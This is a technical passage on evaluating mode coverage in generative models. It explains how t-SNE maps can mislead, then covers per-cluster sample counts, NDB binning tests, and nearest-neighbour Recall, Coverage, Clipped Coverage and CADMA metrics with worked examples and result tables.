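The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The perplexity search then yields the same widths as before, so t-SNE has the same set of possible final maps.

We can always build data in which the squared distance between any two samples is larger by $C$. Each sample gets an extra coordinate of its own, equal to $\sqrt{C/2}$ for that sample and zero for all the others. Any two samples then differ in two of the new coordinates, each of which adds $C/2$ to their squared distance.

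For example, suppose samples are 1 unit apart within a cluster and 10 units apart between clusters. The silhouette score, a common measure of clustering, takes a sample's average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracts its average distance to its own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means wide separation, and 0 means none. All three of these datasets have the same t-SNE maps:

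| Added to squared distances | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 14.14 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 100.005 | 100.499 | 0.005 |

Bergam and colleagues did the same with real data on 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. They built an "impostor" dataset in which all distances were nearly equal, but each cell's neighbours stayed in the same order from nearest to farthest. Its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original's, although its clusters were far weaker by silhouette score. Reducing the data with PCA first, as many people do, breaks the exact equality between maps. But in a test on 1,000 points from two Gaussians, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

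These results are about distances, and clusters can have a low silhouette score even when there is a gap in density between them. Suppose two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 10 apart. Samples from the same cluster are typically 63.2 apart and samples from different clusters 64.0 apart, so the silhouette score is only about 0.01. Yet the clusters hardly overlap along the line through their centres. A t-SNE map that shows two islands is correct in such a case, but the viewer can't tell from the islands whether the gap is large or small compared with the ordinary distance between samples.

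The same cancellation explains why tiny changes in the data can produce very different maps. Adding a large constant to the squared distances and then shrinking the whole dataset brings all the distances close to 1 without changing the possible maps. Doing this to two datasets with completely different maps makes the datasets almost identical, but each keeps its own maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the squared distances by at most about 1%, and obtained a range of very different maps. They chose the changes deliberately, so this shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. Still, distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that researchers have seen t-SNE generate clusters that are not in the data.

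### One point that hides two clusters

A map can also fail to show clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the map. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points. A PCA plot still showed both clusters, with the added point between them.

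The reason is that the mean of high-dimensional data is unusually close to everything. Let each cluster have standard deviation $s$ in each of $D$ dimensions, and let the centres be $\Delta$ apart. The typical squared distance from a sample to another in its cluster is $2Ds^2$, because both samples vary. The squared distance to the overall mean is only

$$Ds^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{4}.$$

The mean is therefore closer to a sample than a typical member of the sample's own cluster is whenever $\Delta < 2s\sqrt{D}$, which is about 89 standard deviations in 2,000 dimensions. Almost every sample has the added point as its nearest neighbour.

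Perplexity makes the damage worse. If the 400 original points were all about equally far apart, then at a perplexity of 30 the added point would take about 55% of each sample's neighbour probability. t-SNE would use a wide Gaussian that spreads the remaining 45% or so thinly over the other points, so the small difference between the two clusters would have little effect. Without the added point, the Gaussian would have to be narrower to single out about 30 neighbours, and most of these would come from the sample's own cluster.

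Bergam and colleagues proved that, with t-SNE at a perplexity of 1, an added point can make it impossible to tell clustered data from completely unclustered data. Nobody would normally use that setting, so the evidence for ordinary settings comes from the researchers' experiments. They also tried UMAP, a related method with stronger attraction between neighbours. It was less sensitive to a single added point, but several added points could still change the shape of its clusters.

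### Where the outliers go

t-SNE pulls even stray samples towards their neighbours. If an outlier's dot moved far from the rest, the map similarities would become too small to balance that pull. Bergam and colleagues used this to prove that no finished map can show an extreme outlier. In a large dataset, the gap between a lone dot and all the others can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the others (or 3.3 units, if they are less than one unit wide).

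An outlier that far away would still be obvious, so the theorem alone is not very worrying. But the gap was much smaller in the experiments, seldom more than 0.2 times the width, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other dots.

In one test on 5,050 records from a set of financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, every fraudulent record was an outlier in the original 30 dimensions. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records separate, but t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary records.

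Another experiment used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a 1,024-dimensional vector from a language model. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not harm the topic clusters on the map, but adding 220 points made by averaging article vectors halved the silhouette score of the original articles. A t-SNE map can therefore fail to reveal many extreme outliers, yet be badly disrupted by a smaller number of averaged points.

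### What this means for a map of generated samples

Given these results, a single blob on a t-SNE map doesn't prove that the samples form a single mode, because the perplexity may be too high or a few central points may have hidden the clusters. Separate islands don't prove that there is a wide gap between the clusters, or that a generator has learned to leave that gap empty. A generated sample plotted among real ones doesn't necessarily resemble them.

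The last problem is particularly serious for bridging. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in genetics. A child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster on a t-SNE or UMAP map instead of between the two. Similarly, an image that is half 3 and half 8 could land among the 3s, and a viewer would count it as a success.

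Bridging samples might also disrupt the whole map, as the added point did. This is an inference from the experiments above, since Bergam and colleagues did not test generated samples. A VAE may produce blends of several clusters, which can lie near the overall mean. If enough real images had these blends as their nearest neighbours, the real clusters could merge on a joint map. A viewer would then see one well-mixed cloud and might conclude that the generator had matched unclustered data almost perfectly.

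The effect may be weaker for images than for the Gaussians in the experiment, because images don't vary independently in thousands of directions. If the real data form islands when mapped alone but not when mapped with the generated samples, one can test for the effect by removing the generated samples nearest the overall mean and running t-SNE again. If the islands come back, the removed samples were probably hiding them.

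In Li and colleagues' t-SNE maps, the GAN digits and the VAE digits each form a single cloud. That therefore wouldn't prove that the models missed clusters, even if real digits formed separate islands with the same settings.

### Perplexity, random starts and crowded plots

Changing the perplexity can create or remove visible groups. Li and Mossel proved that if perplexity is at least $n-1$ for $n$ samples, the lowest possible loss comes from putting every dot in the same place. Ordinary settings are far below that, but users can still choose one that gives the map they expect. *J-PLUS* (2026), a search for unusual objects in a sky survey, tuned perplexity so that objects with the same known classification tended to group together, then checked the groups against other data. This is a reasonable way to look for new objects, but if someone tunes perplexity until the ten digits separate, the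 separation is no longer independent evidence of ten clusters.

The random starting positions can also distort the map. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with its default settings on points along a straight line. The dots became tangled during early exaggeration, and the later steps couldn't untangle them. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) add that the relative positions of clusters are meaningless after early exaggeration from a random start, and that weakly clustered data can form false clusters if this phase goes on too long. So the position of generated dots between two islands doesn't alone show that the samples lie between two clusters.

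Larger samples make rare clusters easier to see but make the layout harder to compute. Linderman and Steinerberger say their guarantee that clusters contract quickly covers common settings only up to roughly 20,000 points. A joint map of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples is at that limit. With more points, clusters contract more slowly, and the usual number of steps may not be enough.

Where dots overlap in a crowded plot, the colour on top hides the one below, so an island can look purely generated when it contains just as many real samples. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using small, transparent dots and drawing the larger groups first. Another option is to compute one joint map and show the real and generated dots in separate panels with the same coordinates.

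### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

Biologists often use these maps to display single-cell data, and much of the debate about them comes from biology. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on a map with its 30 nearest in the original data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets would share only about 14 of their 30 neighbours.

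In their most relevant test for generative models, they mapped two datasets together, one of mouse embryo cells grown inside the uterus and one of cells grown outside it. They measured how well the two groups mixed by counting how many of each cell's neighbours came from the same group. With one way of scaling the data, the groups were well mixed in the original space but less so on the map. With another, some of the cells were completely unmixed in the original space but well mixed on the map. The main examples used UMAP, and the team found similar distortions with t-SNE. If the two groups were real and generated samples, the first error would make a good generator look bad, and the second would hide the mismatch between a bad generator's samples and the real data.

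Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that Chari and Pachter had used inadequate measures of quality. They agreed that the maps don't preserve distances, but argued that better measures of neighbourhoods and classes show the maps can still provide biologically relevant information.

Kobak also co-wrote the review by de Bodt and colleagues, which compares such maps to microscopes and gives examples of discoveries that began with a map, such as clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. Across four datasets, t-SNE preserved close neighbours better than the five other methods compared, including PCA and UMAP. The loss of many neighbours is therefore partly due to drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and a map can show the main groups even if it gets many individual neighbours wrong.

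The two sides mostly disagree about whether the maps are useful for exploring data. Even the defenders don't think a map can settle a specific claim, such as that a model has dropped a cluster. De Bodt and colleagues write that a two- or three-dimensional map "should not be used to support definitive scientific statements about the data", and that any pattern it suggests needs an independent test.

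Many researchers don't follow that advice. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted methods in 21,249 publications and closely read a sample of 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that misinterpretation was common, especially when authors described what a plot showed, and authors often used the plots both to confirm their expectations and to look for new patterns. The review covers PCA and other methods as well as t-SNE and leaves out computer science, so it doesn't show how often papers on generative models make these mistakes.

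### Checking a map

PCA is a good first check because it is a linear projection, which can't increase the distance between two samples. If a PCA plot has an empty strip between two groups, the groups are at least as far apart in the original space as the strip is wide. Overlap in the plot is much weaker evidence that the groups overlap in the original space. When de Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, the first two components captured only 6.6% of the variance. The PCA plot was a blur, while t-SNE showed groups that matched recognisable topics.

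Projecting the samples onto a line through two cluster centres is more sensitive, because the line crosses the gap in question. If a histogram of the projected real samples has two peaks with a dip between them, that is good evidence of two clusters. On the same line, the generated samples will fill the dip if the generator bridges these clusters, and their histogram will be missing a peak if the generator has dropped one. Samples from a third cluster can also fall in the dip, so it helps to leave them out first.

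The line should be chosen with one half of the real data and the histogram drawn with the other half, because the samples used to choose the line can form two peaks along it even when they come from one cluster. Suppose we take 100 samples from a single Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and split them at random into two groups of 50. These samples will form two peaks about 6 standard deviations apart on the line through the two group centres, but new samples will form only one. For the two clusters with centres 10 standard deviations apart in 2,000 dimensions, a line based on 100 samples from each would still separate new samples by about 8 standard deviations.

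*DRtool* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) offers a version of this check that doesn't need a straight line. The program builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the samples in the original space. The user selects two groups on the map, and the program finds the path between them along the tree and can plot the density of samples near it. It also counts how often the tree crosses from one group to the other. Fewer crossings than expected for a single cluster suggest that the groups are really separate.

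Repeating the map with several perplexities and random starts can expose unstable features, but agreement between the maps doesn't show that the gap is wide in the data. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between points leaves the possible maps unchanged at every perplexity. Linderman and Steinerberger warn of a similar danger in using t-SNE and spectral clustering to confirm each other, since t-SNE's early exaggeration can work much like spectral clustering.

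If an expected cluster is missing from the map, the neighbour probabilities can help explain why. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) measures how much of each sample's neighbour probability goes to samples with the same label, and how many of the samples with that label count as its neighbours. If samples of the digit 4, for example, form no group by these measures, no layout based on the neighbour probabilities can be expected to show one. If they do form a group but the map doesn't show it, the layout is at fault.

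Counting neighbours in the original space is a better way to compare real and generated samples than counting them on the map. If the generator is perfect and there are equal numbers of real and generated samples, about half of a real sample's neighbours should be generated. The chance that its 30 nearest neighbours are all real would then be about one in a billion, so a group of real samples with only real neighbours is strong evidence that the generator misses a region. Recall and coverage metrics extend this idea. The number of different generated samples among the neighbours also matters, because a few blends near the overall mean could be close to nearly every real sample.

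## Counting samples per cluster

A more direct way to look for a missing cluster is to count the generated samples in each cluster. We assign every sample to a cluster, compute each cluster's share of the samples, and compare it with that cluster's share of the training data. The shortfalls add up to the missing mass. Assigning the samples is the difficult step, and how to do it depends on what we know about the clusters.

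### Clusters with known centres

In synthetic data made of Gaussians, the experimenter knows where every cluster is. *VEEGAN* (2017), which proposes a GAN designed to avoid mode collapse, introduced a scoring rule that later papers adopted. The experimenter draws 2,500 samples from the generator and assigns each one to the nearest centre. A sample within three standard deviations of that centre counts as high quality, and a cluster counts as captured if it gets at least one high-quality sample.

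Samples further out may be bridging samples, but real data also include a few samples that far out. In two dimensions, a Gaussian sample falls within three standard deviations of its centre with probability $1 - e^{-9/2}$, or 98.9%. Lin and colleagues found the same figure when they applied the rule to real samples in the PacGAN experiments. A generator with a noticeably higher percentage is probably producing samples too close to the centres.

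The limit needs more care in high dimensions. *VEEGAN* also used a mixture of ten 700-dimensional Gaussians and widened the limit to ten standard deviations. But a typical sample from such a Gaussian is about 26 ($\sqrt{700}$) single-coordinate standard deviations from its centre. A ten-standard-deviation limit measured this way would reject almost every real sample. Setting the limit from real samples is safer, for example at the distance that includes 99% of them.

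The number of captured clusters and the share of high-quality samples can each mislead when reported alone. In the *VEEGAN* experiments, 99.3% of an ordinary GAN's samples on the ring of eight clusters were high quality, but they were all in one cluster. On the grid of 25, an unrolled GAN captured 23.6 clusters on average, but only 16% of its samples were high quality.

Even both numbers together say little about proportions. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, in *BourGAN*, therefore also measured the Wasserstein distance between the generated samples and the data. Their results on the ring included:

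| | Clusters captured, out of 8 | Samples far from every centre | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacGAN | 7.8 | 1.79% | 1.41 |
| VEEGAN | 8.0 | 13.23% | 4.90 |
| BourGAN | 8.0 | 0.12% | 0.69 |

PacGAN sometimes missed a cluster, but it matched the data much better than VEEGAN did. BourGAN was best overall. However, only 0.12% of its samples were far from every centre, compared with about 1.1% expected for real samples. This suggests that its clusters were slightly too narrow, by nearly a fifth if they were round Gaussians.

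These counts also depend heavily on the networks and training settings. An ordinary GAN captured 3.3 of the 25 grid clusters in the *VEEGAN* experiments and 17.7 in experiments by Xiao and colleagues. *VEEGAN* notes that some settings recover all 25. Counts can therefore be compared fairly only within the same experiment.

### Classes assigned by a classifier

Nobody knows the cluster centres in real data, but if the data have labels, a classifier can sort the generated samples by class. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, took datasets with equal numbers of images in each class and trained GANs on them without the labels. They then trained a classifier on the same images and used it to label each GAN's output. A GAN that had learned the data would produce every class equally often.

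The researchers tested five GANs on celebrity faces and four of them on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. All of them produced some classes too rarely. On LSUN, the shares looked fairly balanced with three classes, but with five, some classes almost disappeared. Longer training didn't help, and in some GANs the most common class kept changing. Results also varied between datasets, with the Wasserstein GAN, for example, doing fairly well on LSUN but badly on faces. These GANs are now long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

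*Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) counts samples per digit to compare ways of making a diffusion model favour more probable images. With a simple method that reduces the noise added during sampling, 40.4% of the generated MNIST digits were 1s and 28.7% were 9s. Together, these two digits make up about 21% of MNIST, so the missing mass was at least 0.48. The paper's own method kept the shares close to those of the original diffusion model.

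*Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a digit classifier to check whether a sampler gets stuck on one digit. The sampler has no access to the classifier, so the check is more independent.

### How Stacked MNIST is scored

To score a model on the 1,000 three-digit classes of Stacked MNIST, *VEEGAN* and the PacGAN experiments classified 26,000 generated images. Researchers then report how many classes received at least one image, along with the KL divergence between the generated shares $q_j$ and equal shares,

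$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_j q_j \log(1000\,q_j).$$

The number of classes reached can hide severe underrepresentation. A perfect model would produce about 26 images of each class, but a class that appears at a tenth of that rate still has a 93% chance of counting as reached.

Classifier errors can also put images in classes the model never produces. Suppose a model misses one combination and produces the rest in the right proportions, and the classifier misreads 1% of digits, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. There are 27 combinations that differ from the missing one in a single digit, and each supplies about 26 images. Misreadings would therefore put an average of $27 \times 26 \times 0.01/9 = 0.78$ images in the missing class, giving it a 54% chance of counting as reached.

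KL divergence is more informative because it measures how uneven the shares are. It is easier to interpret as $1000\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, the number of equally common classes that would give the same divergence. The table shows this number for some of the results in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025), the paper that introduced R3GAN. PresGAN and MEG are generators trained with an extra reward for variety, and Adv. DSM combines score matching with adversarial training.

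| | Classes reached | KL divergence | Equivalent number of equally common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 959 | 0.73 | 482 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 | 657 |
| Adv. DSM | 1,000 | 1.49 | 225 |
| PresGAN | 1,000 | 0.12 | 887 |
| MEG | 1,000 | 0.031 | 969 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

Adv. DSM reached every class, but its shares were much more uneven than those of the two GANs that missed some.

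The best models now have little room to improve. With 26,000 images, even a perfect generator would have a KL divergence of about 0.019, because random sampling makes the shares slightly uneven. If the table's results come from samples of about that size, the difference between MEG and R3GAN could easily be due to chance.

Models that cover every class can still differ in quality. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three models that run diffusion on compressed images in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*. All three produced samples from all 1,000 classes, but their FID ranged from 7.95 to 16.15.

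Stacked MNIST is still useful for catching serious failures, but success on it is weak evidence that a model would cover 1,000 unrelated clusters. The three digits are independent, so a model only has to learn ten digits in each channel to produce every combination. The classes are also equally common, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model misses rare ones.

### Bins for data without labels

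If there are no labels, we can divide the space into bins and compare the shares in each bin. Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, proposed the following test:

1. Run k-means on the training data to find $K$ centres. The algorithm alternates between assigning each sample to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its samples.
2. Assign every real and generated sample to its nearest centre. The samples that share a centre form a bin.
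3. In each bin, test whether the real and generated shares differ by more than chance would explain.
4. Report the number of statistically different bins (NDB), usually divided by $K$.

Suppose a bin contains a share $p$ of $N_p$ real samples and a share $q$ of $N_q$ generated ones. If $P$ is the bin's share of all the samples pooled together, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt{P(1-P)\left(\frac{1}{N_p}+\frac{1}{N_q}\right)}}.$$

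For example, a bin might hold 5% of 10,000 real samples and 4% of 10,000 generated ones. Then $P$ is 0.045, the denominator is 0.00293, and $z$ is 3.4. If the generator had the right share in this bin, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 1,500 tests.

Richardson and Weiss applied the test to 20,000 samples from each of several models trained on CelebA. They also included a mixture of Gaussians, fitted to whole images by maximum likelihood. The table gives the percentage of bins that differed at the 5% significance level.

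| | 100 bins | 200 bins | 300 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Real test images | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 21 | 12 | 16 |
| Mixture of Gaussians, trained adversarially | 33 | 30 | 22 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 42 | 32 | 27 |
| DCGAN | 68 | 69 | 65 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 76 | 66 | 62 |
| VAE | 78 | 73 | 72 |
| BEGAN | 94 | 85 | 82 |

The mixture of Gaussians did best, even though its images were blurrier than the GANs'. Its training also started from k-means clusters, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But Richardson and Weiss report that other starting points made its score only slightly worse, and that a different clustering method for the bins gave consistent results.

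They also interpret the VAE's high score as mode collapse, but the test doesn't justify that conclusion. If celebrity faces form a single cluster, as Salmona and colleagues suggested, the k-means bins are pieces of that cluster, and a difference between bins doesn't mean that a cluster is missing.

Looking at the images in the bins that differ can help explain the result. For BEGAN, the bins reflected features such as sunglasses, hats, colours and the direction of the face. The test is also used outside images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Generative AI for Video-to-Music Generation* (2025) lists it as a measure of diversity for generated sound.

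### Many bins and a control

If you test a perfect generator on 100 bins at the 5% level, about five will show a significant difference by chance. Richardson and Weiss allow for this by comparing the share of bins that differ with 5%. This comparison is reasonable for judging the generator as a whole, but it doesn't show which differences are real.

We need a stricter limit to conclude that a particular bin is under-supplied. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of bins, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 100 bins, the level becomes 0.05%, which requires a $z$ above 3.48 or below −3.48. The bin in the example has a $z$ of 3.41, just short of this limit. With only 20 bins, the limit would be 3.02, and the bin would exceed it.

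Like a t-SNE map, the test needs a control made from two random halves of the real data, with the bins built from one half. The training images in the table are not a good control because they also supplied the reference shares, so they match too well. The test images are not ideal either, because they may differ systematically from the training images.

The MNIST demonstration on Richardson and Weiss's code page, *gans n gmms*, shows why the choice of control matters. With a limit of three standard errors, no bins differed between the training data and a random set of images held out from it. Four bins differed for the official test set, whose digits come from different writers. When the researchers removed all the 9s from the held-out set, 11 bins differed, including every bin that corresponded to a 9. Removing a known cluster in this way checks whether the test can detect a missing one.

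### How the bins and sample size affect the result

Suppose we split the 5% bin from the example into five equal ones, each with 1% of the real samples and 0.8% of the generated ones. The total shortfall is the same, but each bin has a $z$ of 1.5, so none of the differences is significant at the 5% level. Bins that are too large can also hide a problem, because a bin that contains both a dropped cluster and an overrepresented one may have the right total share.

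The number of bins, $K$, can change which model looks better. In the CelebA results, DCGAN did better than the Wasserstein GAN with 100 bins but slightly worse with 200 or 300, so the test is worth repeating with several values of $K$.

The test is also unreliable for very small bins, because it relies on a Gaussian approximation that fails when counts are low. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) uses similar bins to check for copied training data and requires at least 20 samples in each.

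NDB also depends on the sample size. Shares of 5% and 4% give a $z$ of 1.5 with 2,000 samples of each kind, and 10.8 with 100,000. Given enough samples, the test will find differences in most bins for almost any imperfect generator, so a high NDB doesn't necessarily mean that the differences are large. The missing mass across the bins gives a better idea of their size. Richardson and Weiss suggest another alternative for large samples, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares.

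*Evaluation of Categorical Generative Models* (2022) explains why a failed test is more informative than a passed one. The total variation distance between two sets of bin shares can't exceed the distance between the full distributions. A large distance between the bin shares therefore shows that the generator is wrong, but the distance can also be small for a wrong generator if its errors cancel out within bins.

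### What correct shares can hide

An ordinary classifier has to assign a bridging sample to one of its classes, just as k-means has to assign it to a bin. Zhong and colleagues ran into this problem when they mixed 60,000 images of clothing with 100 images of the digit 1. They generated 900,000 images with each of several models and counted the 1s with an 11-class classifier. The classifier found 13 from a DCGAN and 60 from AdaGAN, which combines several GANs, but none of these looked like a 1. The counts alone would have suggested that both models had captured the digit.

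The classifier also labeled 289 samples from the team's own model as 1s, and the ones the team showed did resemble 1s. Correct proportions would have given about 1,500, so the model captured the rare cluster but produced it too rarely.

The classifier was somewhat less confident about the false 1s, giving them average probabilities of 0.49 and 0.45, compared with 0.68 for images from the team's own model. Rejecting low-confidence images can therefore help, but a classifier may be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. Another option is to reject samples that are further from their nearest centre than almost all real samples are. The rejected share then estimates the between-cluster share $b$ from the first section, with held-out real samples as the baseline.

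Class counts can't detect collapse within a cluster either, but smaller bins sometimes can. If a model produced only one image of each digit, dividing MNIST into 200 bins would reveal the collapse, because the model's samples would fill at most ten of them. In more varied datasets, a class may not even be a single cluster. *VEEGAN* doesn't count classes on CIFAR-10, because the images within each class vary too much to treat the class as a single mode.

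The number of clusters also depends on how distance is measured. Xiao and colleagues found that MNIST forms two clusters when images are compared by their pixels, one for the 1s and one for all the other digits, but ten when the distances are based on a classifier.

Santurkar and colleagues designed a second experiment to detect lost variety within classes. They trained a separate GAN on each of two classes and took equal numbers of images from both, so the class shares were correct. They trained a classifier on the generated images and tested it on real ones. This classifier was only about as accurate as one trained on a hundredth or less of the real data. They attribute the low accuracy to missing variety at the edges of each class, although visual flaws in the generated images could also have contributed.

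A newer approach is to sort the samples by class and measure coverage within each class. *Annealed Lévy Diffusion via Gaussian Surrogate Reverse Dynamics* (2026) does this for MNIST, using two classifiers and averaging the results. For a standard diffusion model, coverage was 86% for 1s but 62% for 8s. Counting the samples of each digit might not reveal this difference.

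## Nearest-neighbour recall and coverage

Counting samples per cluster requires defining the clusters first. Nearest-neighbour metrics skip this step and check whether each real sample has generated samples close to it in a feature space. The distance that counts as close depends on how tightly the samples are packed in that region.

### Two ways to draw the balls

Suppose there are $N$ real samples $r_i$ and $M$ generated samples $g_j$. Let $\rho_k(x)$ be the distance from a sample $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set. A ball with this radius around $x$ reaches $k$ other samples from that set, so balls are smaller where samples are denser.

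Tuomas Kynkäänniemi's team proposed Improved Recall in 2019, and most papers now call it simply Recall. It is the share of real samples that fall inside a ball around some generated sample:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i : \|r_i - g_j\| \le \rho_k(g_j) \text{ for some } j\}\big|.$$

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, put the balls around the real samples instead. Their metric, Coverage, is the share of real samples whose ball contains at least one generated sample:

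$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i : \|r_i - g_j\| \le \rho_k(r_i) \text{ for some } j\}\big|.$$

For example, suppose the real samples form two clusters on a line, one at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the other at 10, 11, 12 and 13. A generator produces seven samples in the first cluster, at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 3, and an eighth somewhere else. With $k = 2$, the scores depend on where the eighth sample is:

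| Eighth sample | Recall | Coverage | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At 11.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

A generated sample at 20 is far from the data, but it doubles Recall. Its second-nearest generated neighbour is at 2.5, so its ball has a radius of 17.5 and contains the whole second cluster. Coverage stays at 0.5 because no real sample's ball reaches 20.

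A sample at 11.5 lies inside all four balls of the second cluster, so Coverage rises to 1 even though that cluster has half the data and only an eighth of the generated samples.

Outliers also inflate Recall for real generators. Naeem and colleagues took images from StyleGAN and picked out those furthest from their generated neighbours. Many of these outliers were distorted. Adding them to the rest raised Recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while Coverage rose by less than 2%.

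### Clusters that receive too few samples

Suppose a model generates only a fraction $f$ of the samples it should in a cluster. The ball around each generated sample extends to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour, so it grows to contain about $k/f$ real samples. There are fewer balls, but each contains more real samples. These effects roughly cancel, so recall changes little until the cluster has almost no generated samples.

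Naeem and colleagues tested Recall and Coverage on a mixture of ten Gaussians in 64 dimensions, gradually moving samples from nine of the clusters into the tenth. Recall did not show the loss until about 90% of the samples were in one cluster, whereas Coverage fell gradually. The same happened with MNIST digits.

Recall can even rise when samples become concentrated in a small share of the classes. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, tested this with real ImageNet photographs in place of generated ones. When they raised the share of photographs from 100 of the 1,000 classes from 10% to 90%, recall rose from 0.711 to 0.740. When they removed the other 900 classes entirely, it fell to 0.362, which is still high for a set with a tenth of the classes. *M3-Score* (2026), a set of metrics for generated medical scans, centres its balls on real images for this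 reason.

Coverage falls sooner, but not in proportion to the loss. A real sample is uncovered if its $k$ nearest neighbours, among real and generated samples together, are all real. With equal numbers of each overall, a neighbour in the under-supplied cluster is real with probability $1/(1+f)$. In a large sample, the cluster's Coverage is therefore about

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+f)^k}.$$

For a perfect generator, $f = 1$ and this becomes $1 - 2^{-k}$, the value that Naeem and colleagues derived. They recommended $k = 5$ with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples, which gives a perfect generator a coverage of about 0.97.

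| Samples received, as a share of the right number | Coverage, $k = 5$ | Coverage, $k = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.85 |

### Clipped Coverage and CADMA

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, count the generated samples in each real sample's ball instead of checking for just one. If the ball around $r_i$ contains $n_i$ of them, the raw score is

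$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min\left(\frac{n_i}{k},\, 1\right).$$

Even a perfect generator would have a raw score of only about 0.75 with $k = 5$, because many balls contain fewer than five generated samples by chance. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculate the raw scores expected for different mixes of good samples and useless noise, then convert each raw score into the matching share of good samples. A final score of 0.4 means that the generator covers the data as well as a set with 40% good samples. If a generator drops one of two equal clusters, its raw score of about 0.47 becomes 0.5, the share of the data it still covers.

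A single generated sample can still count towards many balls. *CADMA* prevents this by pairing real and generated samples one to one. A real sample can pair only with a generated sample inside its ball, and an algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs. The method also limits each ball's radius to the average radius, so that real outliers don't get very large balls.

With equal numbers of real and generated samples, *CADMA* reports three scores:

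- The capacity-aware score, $C$, is the number of pairs divided by $N$.
- The dropping score is Coverage minus $C$, the share of real samples that have a generated sample nearby but no partner.
- The collapse score is the share of generated samples that are inside some ball but have no partner.

In the one-dimensional example with the eighth sample at 11.5, there are four pairs in the first cluster and one in the second. $C$ is therefore 0.625, and the dropping and collapse scores are both 0.375. With the eighth sample at 20, $C$ is 0.5 but the dropping score is zero, because, as noted earlier, that score ignores clusters that vanish completely. The full shortfall is

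$$1 - C = (1 - \text{Coverage}) + \text{dropping score}.$$

This resembles how Xu divides missing mass into lost support and misallocated weight, but it needs no cluster labels. The shortfall also equals the collapse score plus the share of generated samples outside every ball. That share is similar to the between-cluster share $b$.

#### The seven-cluster test

To test the scores, the *CADMA* team started with identical mixtures of seven Gaussians. They gradually moved generated samples from six clusters at once into the seventh, so the correct score fell from 1 to 1/7. The dropping score rose at first, then fell at the end, when the six clusters became completely uncovered. The team also ran a version with CIFAR-10 classes and versions that replaced the removed samples with outliers. The table gives each metric's mean absolute error.

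| | Gaussians, samples moved | Gaussians, outliers added | CIFAR-10, samples moved | CIFAR-10, outliers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| CADMA | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 |

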